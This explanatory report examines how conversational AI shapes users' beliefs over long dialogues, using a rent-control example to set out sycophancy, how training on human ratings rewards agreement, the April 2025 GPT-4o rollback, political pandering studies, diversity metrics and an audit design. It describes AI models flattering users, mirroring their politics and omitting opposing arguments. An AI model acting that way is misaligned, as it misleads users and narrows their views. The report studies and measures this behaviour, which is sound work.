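# How conversational AI shapes users' beliefs and the diversity of their views over long dialogues

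## How a chatbot's reply can change what its user believes

A chatbot, or conversational AI assistant, is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a very large statistical model trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design. Users ask them about politics, health, money and their own relationships, sometimes over many turns and weeks.

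Research on how these conversations affect opinions is young, and its results conflict. People may leave a conversation more certain of what they already thought, with a different view, or with the same view but unaware that anyone serious disputes it. Over millions of users, such changes could make a society's opinions more alike or more divided.

Suppose a tenant thinks rent control (a legal cap on rents or on how fast they can rise) works. One evening she discusses it with a chatbot for twenty turns, each consisting of one message from her and the chatbot's reply.

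*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an assistant's replies to agree with, affirm or flatter the user beyond what the evidence warrants. *Belief reinforcement* and *persuasion* are changes in the user's beliefs. Reinforcement is a rise in the strength or certainty of a view she already held, and persuasion is a change toward a position the assistant argues for, whatever she believed before. Replies can be sycophantic without changing her beliefs, and a scrupulously fair assistant will reinforce her belief if the evidence happens to support it.

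Researchers define sycophancy differently. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count only agreement with a false belief. That definition is easy to treat mathematically, but it fits rent control badly because much of that dispute is about who should bear the cost, which is a question of values rather than fact. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) distinguish overt agreement from a subtler form, called perspective mirroring in this report, in which the assistant explains a subject from the user's political viewpoint without endorsing that viewpoint.

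### What the model reads before it replies

A language model writes its reply using what it learned in training, which stays fixed during the conversation, and the context, which is all the text it receives along with the latest message. It carries nothing else over from one turn to the next. Each turn sends the whole context again, according to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, Anthropic's lesson for users of its assistant Claude.

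When the tenant writes her twentieth message, the model receives it along with her first nineteen messages and its own nineteen replies. Its earlier replies matter as much as her messages. If the model conceded at turn four that landlords exaggerate their costs, that concession is part of the text it uses to write turn five.

This has plenty of room to build up, because current Claude models accept up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the application can have the model summarize it and continue from the summary, which may drop details. The model's accuracy and recall also fall as the context grows, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*.

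The context also holds text that the tenant did not write that evening. The developer's standing instructions, or system prompt, come first and cover things like tone and safety. The software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about its context and learned that Anthropic's published system prompt leaves out the blocks on memory, past chats and web search that follow it.

ChatGPT can also draw on stored memories, whose development OpenAI describes in its announcement *Dreaming*. From April 2024 ChatGPT could save notes, mostly when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that creates memories from past chats without being asked, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole system around that process. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the possible sources include past chats, saved notes, the user's custom instructions, files and connected apps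 such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Memory can also affect the queries ChatGPT sends to a search engine. Users can look up which sources contributed to a reply, though the list may be incomplete.

A memory system can work simply by adding notes from earlier chats to a user's new question. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested several commercial and open systems this way. It gave each system an earlier chat to extract notes from, then pasted the notes the system returned for a new question above that question as a bulleted list. For the tenant, the list might include "rents a flat", "had a steep rent increase last year" and "volunteers for a tenants' union".

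A user who opens her first conversation with "Does rent control work?" reveals almost nothing about her views. By turn twenty, the conversation also contains her complaints about her landlord, the objections she dismissed and the replies she thanked the model for. Shapira and colleagues point out that a stance can build up like this over several messages without the user ever stating it. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 90 queries per person over two weeks of ordinary use, and found that adding such material to the context often made models more agreeable.

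Adapting to all this often serves the user well. The assistant can cite the law in her city and skip what she already knows. But a note that someone is vegetarian, which the assistant should respect, looks much like a note that someone sides with tenants, which it might do better to set aside.

### Why training on human ratings rewards agreement

How a model responds to such hints depends on its training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

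People supply some of those signals. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by giving each reply a score, so that the bigger the gap between two scores, the more often the higher-scoring reply should win. The chatbot then trains against those scores. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the result is

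new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β stands for how hard the developers push. Some made-up numbers show what this does. Suppose the model originally goes along with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and the reward model scores those replies one point above the ones that correct her. At β = 1 the rate of agreement rises to 54%, and at β = 2 to 76%. A model that started out agreeing only 1% of the time would still be under 3% at β = 1. Firm knowledge therefore protects against the effect, and a model is most exposed on questions where it could have gone either way.

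In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters favour replies that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, had a language model label them for 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, and worked out which features predicted the preferred reply. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors. The effect was still small, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

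Reward models inherit this mixture. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user leans toward a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one that scored best. With more replies to choose from, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Training on ratings amplifies whichever kind of reply the reward model already scores higher on a given question, and on most of these factual questions that was the correcting reply.

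The bias also favours whatever stance the user signals, whatever its politics, so it can reward agreeing with both the tenant and her landlord even when they disagree about rent control. Collecting ratings from equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the policy would not remove it.

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model that made it more sycophantic. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

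According to the longer account, the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well on the company's standard behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. Those results were likely to favour a sycophantic model. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which participants rated sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy.

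OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and because it had changed several things at once, it is unclear from this episode how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The episode fits a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested, that ratings favor agreement most when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as users do when they give a thumbs-up. Independent raters may not share the writer's mistake.

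### Four routes from a reply to a belief

At turn three the tenant asks what happened in cities that tried rent control. The assistant tells her that tenants in controlled flats tended to stay longer, and that some landlords took their flats off the rental market. She had not known about the landlords, and she now has a few doubts. The reply has changed her view by giving her *new information*. Such information can move her view in either direction, and if it is accurate, it is what most people hope to get from an assistant.

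At turn eight of a conversation about housing, the user writes, "So basically it works, right?" The assistant replies that she has identified the central point. The reply makes her more confident without teaching her anything about housing. This route, *agreement with an existing view*, results in belief reinforcement. According to Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, even a perfectly logical person can be misled this way if she treats the reply as independent evidence.

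At turn thirteen the assistant argues that building more homes would help renters more than capping rents, and it answers her objections. If her view shifts, that is persuasion through *argument for another view*. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against the most polarised political views of 1,035 participants, whose positions on the issues became less polarised. An argument differs from information in that somebody, or something, picked the facts to suit a conclusion. The two are hard to separate in practice, since chatbots seem to persuade largely by producing many factual claims, as Ghosh and colleagues report.

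In all twenty turns, the assistant never brings up housing allowances paid directly to tenants, or the complaint that controlled flats often go to people who could afford more, so she never gets to consider either. *Omission* is the hardest route to catch because no sentence in the transcript is wrong. An auditor can find a flattering phrase or a false statistic by reading the transcript, but can find a missing argument only by comparing the transcript with a list of what a fuller answer would have contained.

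The selective supply of facts may also explain much of the effect usually attributed to flattery. Iyer summarises an experiment in which Steve Rathje and colleagues tried to separate the two. Among chatbots that supplied facts, the sycophantic one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did. The researchers found no such difference among chatbots that supplied no facts, and concluded that the selective supply of facts was the main cause. That conclusion is reasonable, but the sycophantic chatbot's facts supported the user's view while the disagreeable one's opposed it, so some of the gap could come from the disagreeable chatbot making people's attitudes more moderate.

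Real replies combine these routes. For example, "You're right, and studies show that rent control keeps people in their homes" contains a compliment, a fact and an omission.

### Private echo chambers or a common middle

There are two opposing expectations about what happens next. The first is that chatbots act as private echo chambers. The assistant can infer what each user thinks, and its training somewhat encourages it to agree, so the tenant and her landlord could ask the same product the same questions and end up disagreeing more. *AI Pandering*, a study of political conversations between ChatGPT and invented users, supports this expectation. The chatbot moved toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations, most strongly when that viewpoint was extreme. It also recommended ideologically distinct news sources to different users and expressed different degrees of confidence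 in identical facts.

Chatbots may instead draw people toward a common, expert-leaning middle, because people use the same handful of models and the developers aim for accuracy and balance. Anthropic, for example, has described training Claude toward the trait "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". According to a summary of his essay on the news site Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams takes up the journalist Dylan Matthews's idea that language models push people's senses of reality closer together, whereas social media pulled them apart. John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026) compared popular chatbots with a large survey of political opinion. It reported that all of them nudge people away from the most extreme positions, with Grok, for example, pulling toward the centre-right.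 A critic in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" as social science.

Moving users toward a common middle may also be harmful. Ghosh and colleagues list echo chambers and the compression of cultural and moral diversity among the harms of today's chatbots, and they blame both on the chatbots' design as a single authoritative voice.

A chatbot can pander to a user and still give answers more moderate than the user's own view, because pandering is measured from the chatbot's usual answer and moderation from the user's position. Suppose support for rent control is scored from 0 to 100. The chatbot's answers to a stranger score 45, a tenant's view scores 90, and her landlord's scores 10. After twenty turns, the chatbot's replies to the tenant have drifted up to 65, and its replies to the landlord have drifted down to 30. It has pandered to both of them, but its replies are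 still more moderate than what either believes.

If each user moves five points toward those replies, she to 85 and he to 15, the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 70, which counts as convergence. But both may have become more certain over the same evening, and perhaps neither heard the other side's best argument.

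## Choosing measures of viewpoint diversity

The chatbot could have both brought the tenant and her landlord closer together and made them more entrenched. A researcher who measured only the gap between their views would report the first effect, and one who measured only their certainty might report the second.

Some measures concern *beliefs*, what people think before and after a conversation. Others concern *exposure diversity*, the variety of viewpoints a user comes across, whether or not she pays attention to or accepts them. The two kinds of measure can give opposite results in the same study, so it helps to distinguish them.

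### What people believe

Suppose five people rate rent control from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour) before and after talking to a chatbot. The *mean shift* is the change in their average rating. *Extremity* is how far one person's rating is from the scale's midpoint of 4.

*Between-person diversity* is how much views differ across the group. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each rating and the group's average. Another measure is the gap between camps, which is the average rating of people who began in favour minus the average rating of those who began against. Experiments on polarisation look at whether this gap narrows (*convergence*) or widens (*divergence*).

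The table shows five people who begin at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and three things that could happen to them.

| | Ratings | Average | Mean extremity | Standard deviation | Gap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.41 | 3 |
| All move halfway to the middle | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| The outer four move one point outward | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.28 | 5 |
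| All end at 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the people move toward the middle or away from it, four of the five change their minds, but the average stays at 4. A researcher who reported only the mean shift would conclude that nothing had changed.

If everyone moves halfway to the middle, extremity and the standard deviation both fall by half. Less extremity can therefore mean less diversity between people, and whether that is good depends on what one was worried about. If chatbots do nudge people away from extreme positions, as Burn-Murdoch reported, their users could become both more moderate and more alike. But the two measures don't always change together. When everyone ends at 6, extremity is as high as when the outer four moved outward, but no diversity remains.

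The standard deviation can also change when the gap does not. If one supporter moves from 6 to 7 and the other from 5 to 4, the supporters' average is still 5.5 and the gap is still 3. The standard deviation rises from 1.41 to 1.67 because the supporters' views are now further apart.

*Certainty* needs its own question, such as how sure someone is on a scale from 0 to 100. The tenant might rate rent control 6 both times while their certainty rises from 60 to 85. This is belief reinforcement, but it wouldn't change any number in the table. Measuring certainty matters most for people who start at 7, because their rating can't go any higher.

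*Within-person range* is how many positions and arguments one person knows, takes seriously or gives some probability. Researchers can ask her to list arguments on each side, rate how reasonable she finds each one, or divide 100 points among possible answers. These measures can give different results because people often know arguments they think are foolish. Range and between-person diversity can also move in opposite directions. If a million users learn the same ten arguments from the same chatbot, each user knows more arguments, but the group becomes more alike.

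### What the replies contain

The obvious way to measure exposure is to count arguments. Say a reply gives eight arguments for rent control and two against. *Entropy* turns the split into one number:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the arguments that support viewpoint i. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, H is 0.72 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, the most that two viewpoints can give, and ten arguments on one side give 0. The result is the same whichever side has the eight.

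Entropy is a logarithm, so a value of 0.72 does not mean 72% of full diversity. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) undo the logarithm to get an effective number of viewpoints, which is the number of equally common viewpoints that would produce the same entropy. For the eight-to-two reply it is 2^0.72, or about 1.65, compared with 2 for an even split. A source with twice the effective number is twice as diverse. They applied the measure to 70 million claims from 27 language models on 155 topics and found that the diversity of models' claims had grown substantially over three years.

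The same calculation can measure the range of views one person considers possible. Suppose the tenant gives an 80% chance that rent control helps tenants overall, 15% that it makes little difference and 5% that it hurts them. She then has about 1.8 effective positions. If the chatbot shifts those probabilities to 95%, 4% and 1%, the number falls to about 1.3, though she may well give the same rating on the seven-point scale.

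Entropy describes one user's exposure. To compare what different users see, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of items two users both saw divided by the number of distinct items either saw. If the tenant hears arguments A, B, C and D and her landlord hears C, D, E and F, they share two of six arguments, so the similarity is 0.33. For a larger group, the measure is the average over all pairs.

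Entropy and overlap together can distinguish private echo chambers from a common middle. Each user may hear a narrower set of arguments in either case, but the overlap between opposing users falls in echo chambers, as each narrows into a separate niche, and rises in a common middle. The absolute values mean little without a comparison. Yang, Sun and colleagues simulated shoppers who saw five products at a time from a catalogue of 2,420, and after 15 rounds the average overlap ranged from 0.06 to 0.22 depending on the recommender. Rent control, by contrast, has perhaps a dozen main arguments, so any two users will share many of them by chance.

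None of these measures depends on whether anybody holds the views in question. For that, researchers compare the reply with a list of views that people actually hold. In a survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, define two fractions:

coverage = views both held and voiced ÷ views held

validity = views both held and voiced ÷ views voiced

If people hold five views on rent control and a reply includes three of them plus one that nobody holds, its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and its validity is 3/4 = 0.75. Coverage measures omissions, which are hard to see in a transcript.

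A coverage of 1 is usually an unrealistic target, because even people do not cover each other's views completely. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) therefore held back a second group of people, equal in size to the sample of model outputs, and scored it the same way. When the task was to think up uses for everyday objects, the second group covered 89% of the first group's answers. Five language models averaged 21% at a low temperature, a setting that keeps their choice of words predictable. At a higher temperature they averaged 50%, but their validity, the share of their answers that fell within the human range, dropped from 97% to 92%.

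A passing mention also raises coverage as much as a full discussion does. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared book reviews by people and by models. They found that some models covered nearly the full range of human perspectives but gave the rarer ones much less than their share. An assistant could likewise mention the landlord's case only once in twenty turns and still get a full coverage score.

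### Asking the people who hold the views

Somebody still has to decide which views people hold and whether a reply fairly represents them. A landlord, for example, may feel that a sentence starting "some critics claim" doesn't do his position justice. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) left both decisions to ordinary people. Their test, Overton-Bench, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as reasonable.

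They recruited 1,208 Americans who resembled the national population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant got three out of 60 questions about values, and for each question did three things:

- wrote a short statement of her own view
- rated replies from eight language models, from 1 to 5, for how well each represented that view
- voted to agree, disagree or stay neutral on at least ten statements by other participants

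A clustering program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if the people in that group gave the reply an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints its replies covered, averaged over the questions.

On gun control, for example, the votes produced six viewpoints. A reply that satisfied only the supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and a group with a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, which gives the same reply 0.66. Both versions are valid, but they give very different impressions of the reply.

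The eight models, from 2024 and 2025, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that satisfied only one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score is 0.69, so about a third of the viewpoints were not well represented by any model. In the weighted version, seven of the eight models scored lower than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because their members do not all agree on whether a reply represents them.

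These scores do not show that the replies left out most views. Participants rated how far a reply represented their perspective, and someone whose view is one of six in a balanced answer may well give it a 3. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to express more views, changed the automated version of the test because of this problem. The test had asked whether a single user would feel that the entire reply represented her view, and the researchers changed the question to whether the reply included that view among others. The second question suits research on what users learn from a chatbot, since the tenant can learn her landlord's argument from a reply that he would feel only partly represents his view.

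Coverage is also different from political neutrality. A vague centrist answer may offend neither party and still leave out most of what people think. Overton-Bench shares 15 questions and seven models with an earlier study of political slant. Among those models, the ones with higher coverage on the shared questions tended to be the ones people had judged more slanted (coverage and neutrality had a correlation of −0.41), though with only seven models this could easily be chance. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best coverage on those questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier study, so a developer who aims only for neutrality may not also get coverage.

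Collecting human ratings for every new model is slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them from a participant's written view and her ratings of other replies. Its ranking of the models was close to the human one (a rank correlation of 0.88). Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, hardly better than the 0.70 from simply using the participant's average rating of the other replies. It also overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh of the eight models by human ratings but first by Gemini's predictions. The automated score is good enough for rough comparisons during development, but not for deciding which of two similar assistants covers more viewpoints.

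### What kind of diversity a democracy needs

Whether rare views should count as much as common ones is partly a question about what public debate is for. Research on news recommenders, the programs that pick articles for each reader, addresses it directly. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) derived five measures from theories of democracy, and Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, put them all on one scale:

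- *Calibration* compares the topics and difficulty of the recommended articles with what the user has read before.
- *Fragmentation* is how much the news events in different users' recommendations differ.
- *Activation* concerns how emotional the articles are.
- *Representation* concerns the mix of viewpoints.
- *Alternative voices* is about how often people from minority groups appear.

Each measure is the distance between two mixes: what the recommender showed, and a reference such as the pool of available articles, the user's own history or another user's recommendations. RADio calculates the distance from the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

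JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is entropy, P and Q are the two mixes and M is their average. The square root of this number runs from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

The choice of reference depends on the theory of democracy. Suppose eight out of ten arguments in circulation favour rent control, and a chatbot's reply has the same mix. On a *participatory* view, people should hear opinions in proportion to their weight in society, so the distance is 0 and the reply is ideal. On a *deliberative* view, each side should get an equal hearing, and the distance from an even split is 0.27. On a *critical* view, the media should amplify voices that people seldom hear, so the reference is the reverse mix and the distance is 0.53. The *liberal* view sets no target mix, because it holds that people should get what suits them. By that standard, an assistant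 that adapts to the tenant's outlook may be working as it should.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that there is no single gold standard and that each news organisation has to choose its own. *Informfully Recommenders*, a software toolkit by Heitz, Li and colleagues (2025), makes this choice explicit. For some of its algorithms, editors specify a target in advance, such as fifty mentions for each of two parties. Studies of chatbots rarely involve an editor who could set a target, but a researcher who calls a reply one-sided is also assuming one, and readers can judge the result better if they know what it is.

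RADio also accounts for order, since people are less likely to look at items further down a list. It weights each item by 1 divided by its rank. In a list of ten arguments, two that oppose rent control have 51% of the total weight if they come at the top and 7% if they come at the bottom. These weights come from research on lists of links. People may read a chatbot's answer more evenly, so anyone applying the weights to chatbot answers should check how far down people read.

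### How the measures mislead

"Rent control keeps people in their homes" and "Caps on rent let tenants stay put" make the same argument in different words, but a program that counts sentences will count them as two. Wright and colleagues merge two claims when a language model trained for the task judges that each follows from the other. From their checks, they estimate the rate of missed matches at about 14%, so their counts of distinct claims are probably somewhat too high. Comparisons between models are more reliable if the program misses paraphrases equally often for each model.

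An assistant can also raise its count by adding views that nobody holds, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity. But validity depends on who supplied the reference list. If nobody surveyed thought of paying housing allowances directly to tenants, a reply that suggests it loses points even though the idea is good. It is therefore worth reading the "invalid" views before counting them as the model's errors.

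On settled facts, diversity is the wrong goal. A reply that gives half its arguments to the claim that vaccines cause autism scores 1 bit of entropy, while an accurate one scores 0. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. The second condition would let in popular falsehoods. Overton-Bench avoids the problem by leaving out questions that facts can settle, but real conversations mix these with questions that facts can't settle. For example, evidence can help answer whether rent control reduces the number of flats on the market, but not who should bear the cost. A fair score would check the first part for accuracy and the second for coverage of different views. Where the evidence is mixed, an accurate answer includes the uncertainty. Wu and Bodhwani make a related point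 about opinions, which is that if nearly everyone agrees, a model whose answers nearly all agree is representing people correctly.

Many studies avoid counting by using *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. People who disagree are usually talking about the same thing, so their texts can have high similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about a grant programme that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. After the researchers negated one of them, the similarity rose to 0.98. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports trying embeddings as a measure of diversity between opinions and abandoning them because they were too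 sensitive to wording.

Embeddings are a reasonable guide to whether texts have similar content. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compared cosine similarity with people's ratings of how alike two news texts were and found a correlation of 0.95, though from only five pairs. However, the measure fails for disagreement because opposing claims, such as "rent control works" and "rent control does not work", also have similar content.

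*From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) measures disagreement directly. For each topic, it takes a list of relevant concepts and records whether an argument is against each one (−1), neutral (0) or in favour (1). For rent control, the concepts might be tenants' security, housing supply and landlords' property rights. The argument that families should be able to stay in their homes whatever it costs the owner would be (1, 0, −1). The argument that caps shrink the market and take what belongs to the owner would be (0, 1, 1). The two conflict only over property rights, which a single similarity score could not show. However, somebody has to choose the concepts, and the measure misses arguments about anything outside the list.

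### Exposure is not attention

Even a perfect measure of exposure doesn't show what the user took in. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited six months of records from a mobile news app with 1,583 user profiles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy of news categories was 0.84 for recommendations and 0.54 for clicks. The largest category made up 37% of the recommendations and 69% of the clicks. Measuring only the recommendations would have made the users' reading look more varied than it was.

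Part of such a gap in entropy arises because people click on far fewer articles than the app recommends. Someone who opened only two articles, both about politics, has an entropy of zero however broad her interests are. The gap averaged 0.29 when calculated separately for each user. Park then randomly sampled each user's recommendations to match the number of articles she had clicked. The gap was then only 0.03 among users with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten.

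Park also calculated a concentration index, the sum of the squared category shares, which is the chance that two random picks come from the same category. For the 251 users with the fullest records, the index was 0.08 higher for clicks than for an equal number of recommendations. Even after the correction, then, people narrowed their own reading somewhat, but by much less than the raw figures suggest.

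The recommendations may not have caused even that. Only 11% of the clicks Park could check were on articles in that day's recommended list, and about two-thirds of all clicks came through the app's headline sections. The records also show which articles people opened but not how long they read. News categories don't measure diversity of viewpoint either, because ten articles about politics may express ten opinions or only one.

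Chatbot conversations usually produce no clicks to count. The tenant receives each reply as a block of text, and she may read the paragraph that agrees with her and skim the rest. If her next message asks about landlords' costs, that suggests she noticed them. A better test is to ask her a day later which arguments she remembers on each side. This connects exposure to within-person range, and it can show whether an argument was absent from the replies or present but not remembered.

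### Scoring a whole dialogue

Most of these measures were designed for single replies or lists, and a twenty-turn conversation can look quite different from its individual replies. Suppose the chatbot gives only arguments for rent control in its first ten replies and only arguments against it in the next ten. Every reply has an entropy of 0, but the whole dialogue may have an entropy of 1 bit. If every reply instead repeats the same two arguments, one on each side, each reply looks perfectly balanced, but the tenant hears only two arguments in twenty turns.

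The interpretation of one well-known finding depends on whether diversity is measured within a single reply or across several. Earlier work found that models give less varied answers after the training that turns them into assistants. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that this is largely because an assistant's longer answer combines material that used to be spread over several answers and leaves out irrelevant content. A user who reads only one reply may therefore see more variety than before, even though variety across replies has fallen.

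*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026), a study of opinions that language models generate, shows how to compare conversations with different formats. Yao had a model extract every opinion from single answers, three-round interviews and group discussions as a sentence that makes sense on its own. This removed pleasantries such as "I agree with your point". People accepted 98% of the 398 extracted opinions they checked.

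Yao's procedure also discards factual statements. That would be a mistake in research on beliefs, because the selective supply of facts may account for much of what looks like the effect of flattery. A version for chatbots should keep the facts and record the turn in which each item appears, which side it supports and who brought it up. When the assistant repeats an objection that the tenant raised herself, it adds nothing to her exposure. Recording whether the assistant developed an argument or mentioned it only to dismiss it would also be useful.

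Researchers can then count each argument once or count every mention. If the tenant hears nine times that rent control keeps people in their homes and once that it reduces the supply of flats, counting each argument once gives an entropy of 1 bit, because she has heard one argument on each side. Counting every mention gives 0.47 bits. The first figure reflects what she had a chance to learn, and the second reflects emphasis, which may matter more for how certain she becomes. Researchers can easily report both.

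Longer conversations contain more arguments because they are longer. Yao corrects for this by drawing equal-sized random samples from each condition thirty times and averaging the results. Wright and colleagues point out that equal-sized samples still put the more diverse source at a disadvantage, because they miss more of its rare claims. They estimate how complete each sample is, mainly from the number of claims that appear only once, and reduce all samples to the same level of completeness.

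Dialogues also differ by chance. When Yao randomly split opinions from the same condition into two halves, about 30% of the kinds of opinion in one half had no close match in the other. So if a chatbot raised some arguments with the tenant that it did not raise with her landlord, that alone is no evidence that it treated them differently. A researcher would need to run the tenant's conversation several times, measure how much the arguments vary between runs, and count only the difference between the tenant's and landlord's conversations that exceeds this variation.

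Finally, plotting coverage after each turn shows when the range of views stopped growing, which a single total for the dialogue does not. A curve that flattens after turn six might mean that the assistant had run out of arguments, or that the tenant had made her own view clear by then. The second explanation is a serious possibility. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which checks replies against the separate claims people made in real online discussions, found that models cover fewer of those claims once they have information about the user's beliefs.

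## Measuring whether replies bend toward the user as a dialogue grows

If models cover fewer views once they have information about the user, they may be dropping the views she disagrees with. Researchers can test this without recruiting participants by scripting the user's side of a conversation, or having a language model write it, and scoring only the assistant's replies. Such an audit measures how the replies change, but not whether a real user would believe them.

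### The flipped-view audit

An audit of rent control could go like this:

1. Fix a set of questions, such as "Should our city cap rents?", and keep their wording the same throughout.
2. Write three users who differ only in their view: one in favour, one against and one who gives no view. In some runs the user states the view, and in others she only hints at it.
3. Vary the length of the conversation before the question, for example one, five or twenty turns.
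4. Run everything with memory on and with memory off.
5. Score each reply for agreement (which side it takes and how firmly), framing (whose terms and concerns it adopts) and omission (which arguments from a prepared list are missing).

Three users, three lengths and two memory settings make 18 conversations per question. Using fifty questions and running each conversation ten times to average out chance variation brings the total to 9,000.

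Flipping the user's view separates sycophancy from a correct answer that happens to please. Suppose the tenant writes that rent caps help people stay in their homes, and the assistant agrees. It may be flattering her or reporting the evidence accurately, and her conversation alone can't show which. So the researchers also send the question from a landlord who writes that caps make no difference to how long tenants stay. If the assistant tells him that caps do help tenants stay, its answer did not depend on the user. If it agrees with him too, the researchers know that at least one of the two answers is wrong, without having to decide which.

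Questions of value may have no correct answer, but the difference in scores still measures bending. In the earlier example, the replies scored 45 for a stranger, 65 for the tenant and 30 for the landlord. The tenant's and landlord's scores are 35 points apart, with 20 points from bending toward the tenant and 15 from bending toward the landlord. Without the stranger's score, the researchers couldn't distinguish this assistant from one that favours tenants by default and bends only for landlords.

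Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, made this three-way comparison with ChatGPT-4o. They used custom instructions or memory to give it four statements typical of a Republican or a Democratic voter, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. A third, neutral persona came with no statements. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more when answering the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more when answering the Democratic one. Its answers to the neutral persona were most similar to its answers to the Democratic persona with custom instructions, so its default was probably closer to the Democratic side. Because the study used only eight questions, its results illustrate the effect rather than provide a good estimate of it.

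A test that reverses the user's view has to keep the facts the same. If the landlord mentions that his repair bills have doubled and the tenant doesn't, the assistant may have good reason to answer them differently.

A model that lacks the answer may reasonably defer to the user, which can also look like sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore keeps only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options swap places. It then adds a user's wrong opinion. In all three models it tested, opinions stated over several rounds flipped more answers than an opinion stated once. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the wording of the user's objection also matters. An audit should therefore use several wordings.

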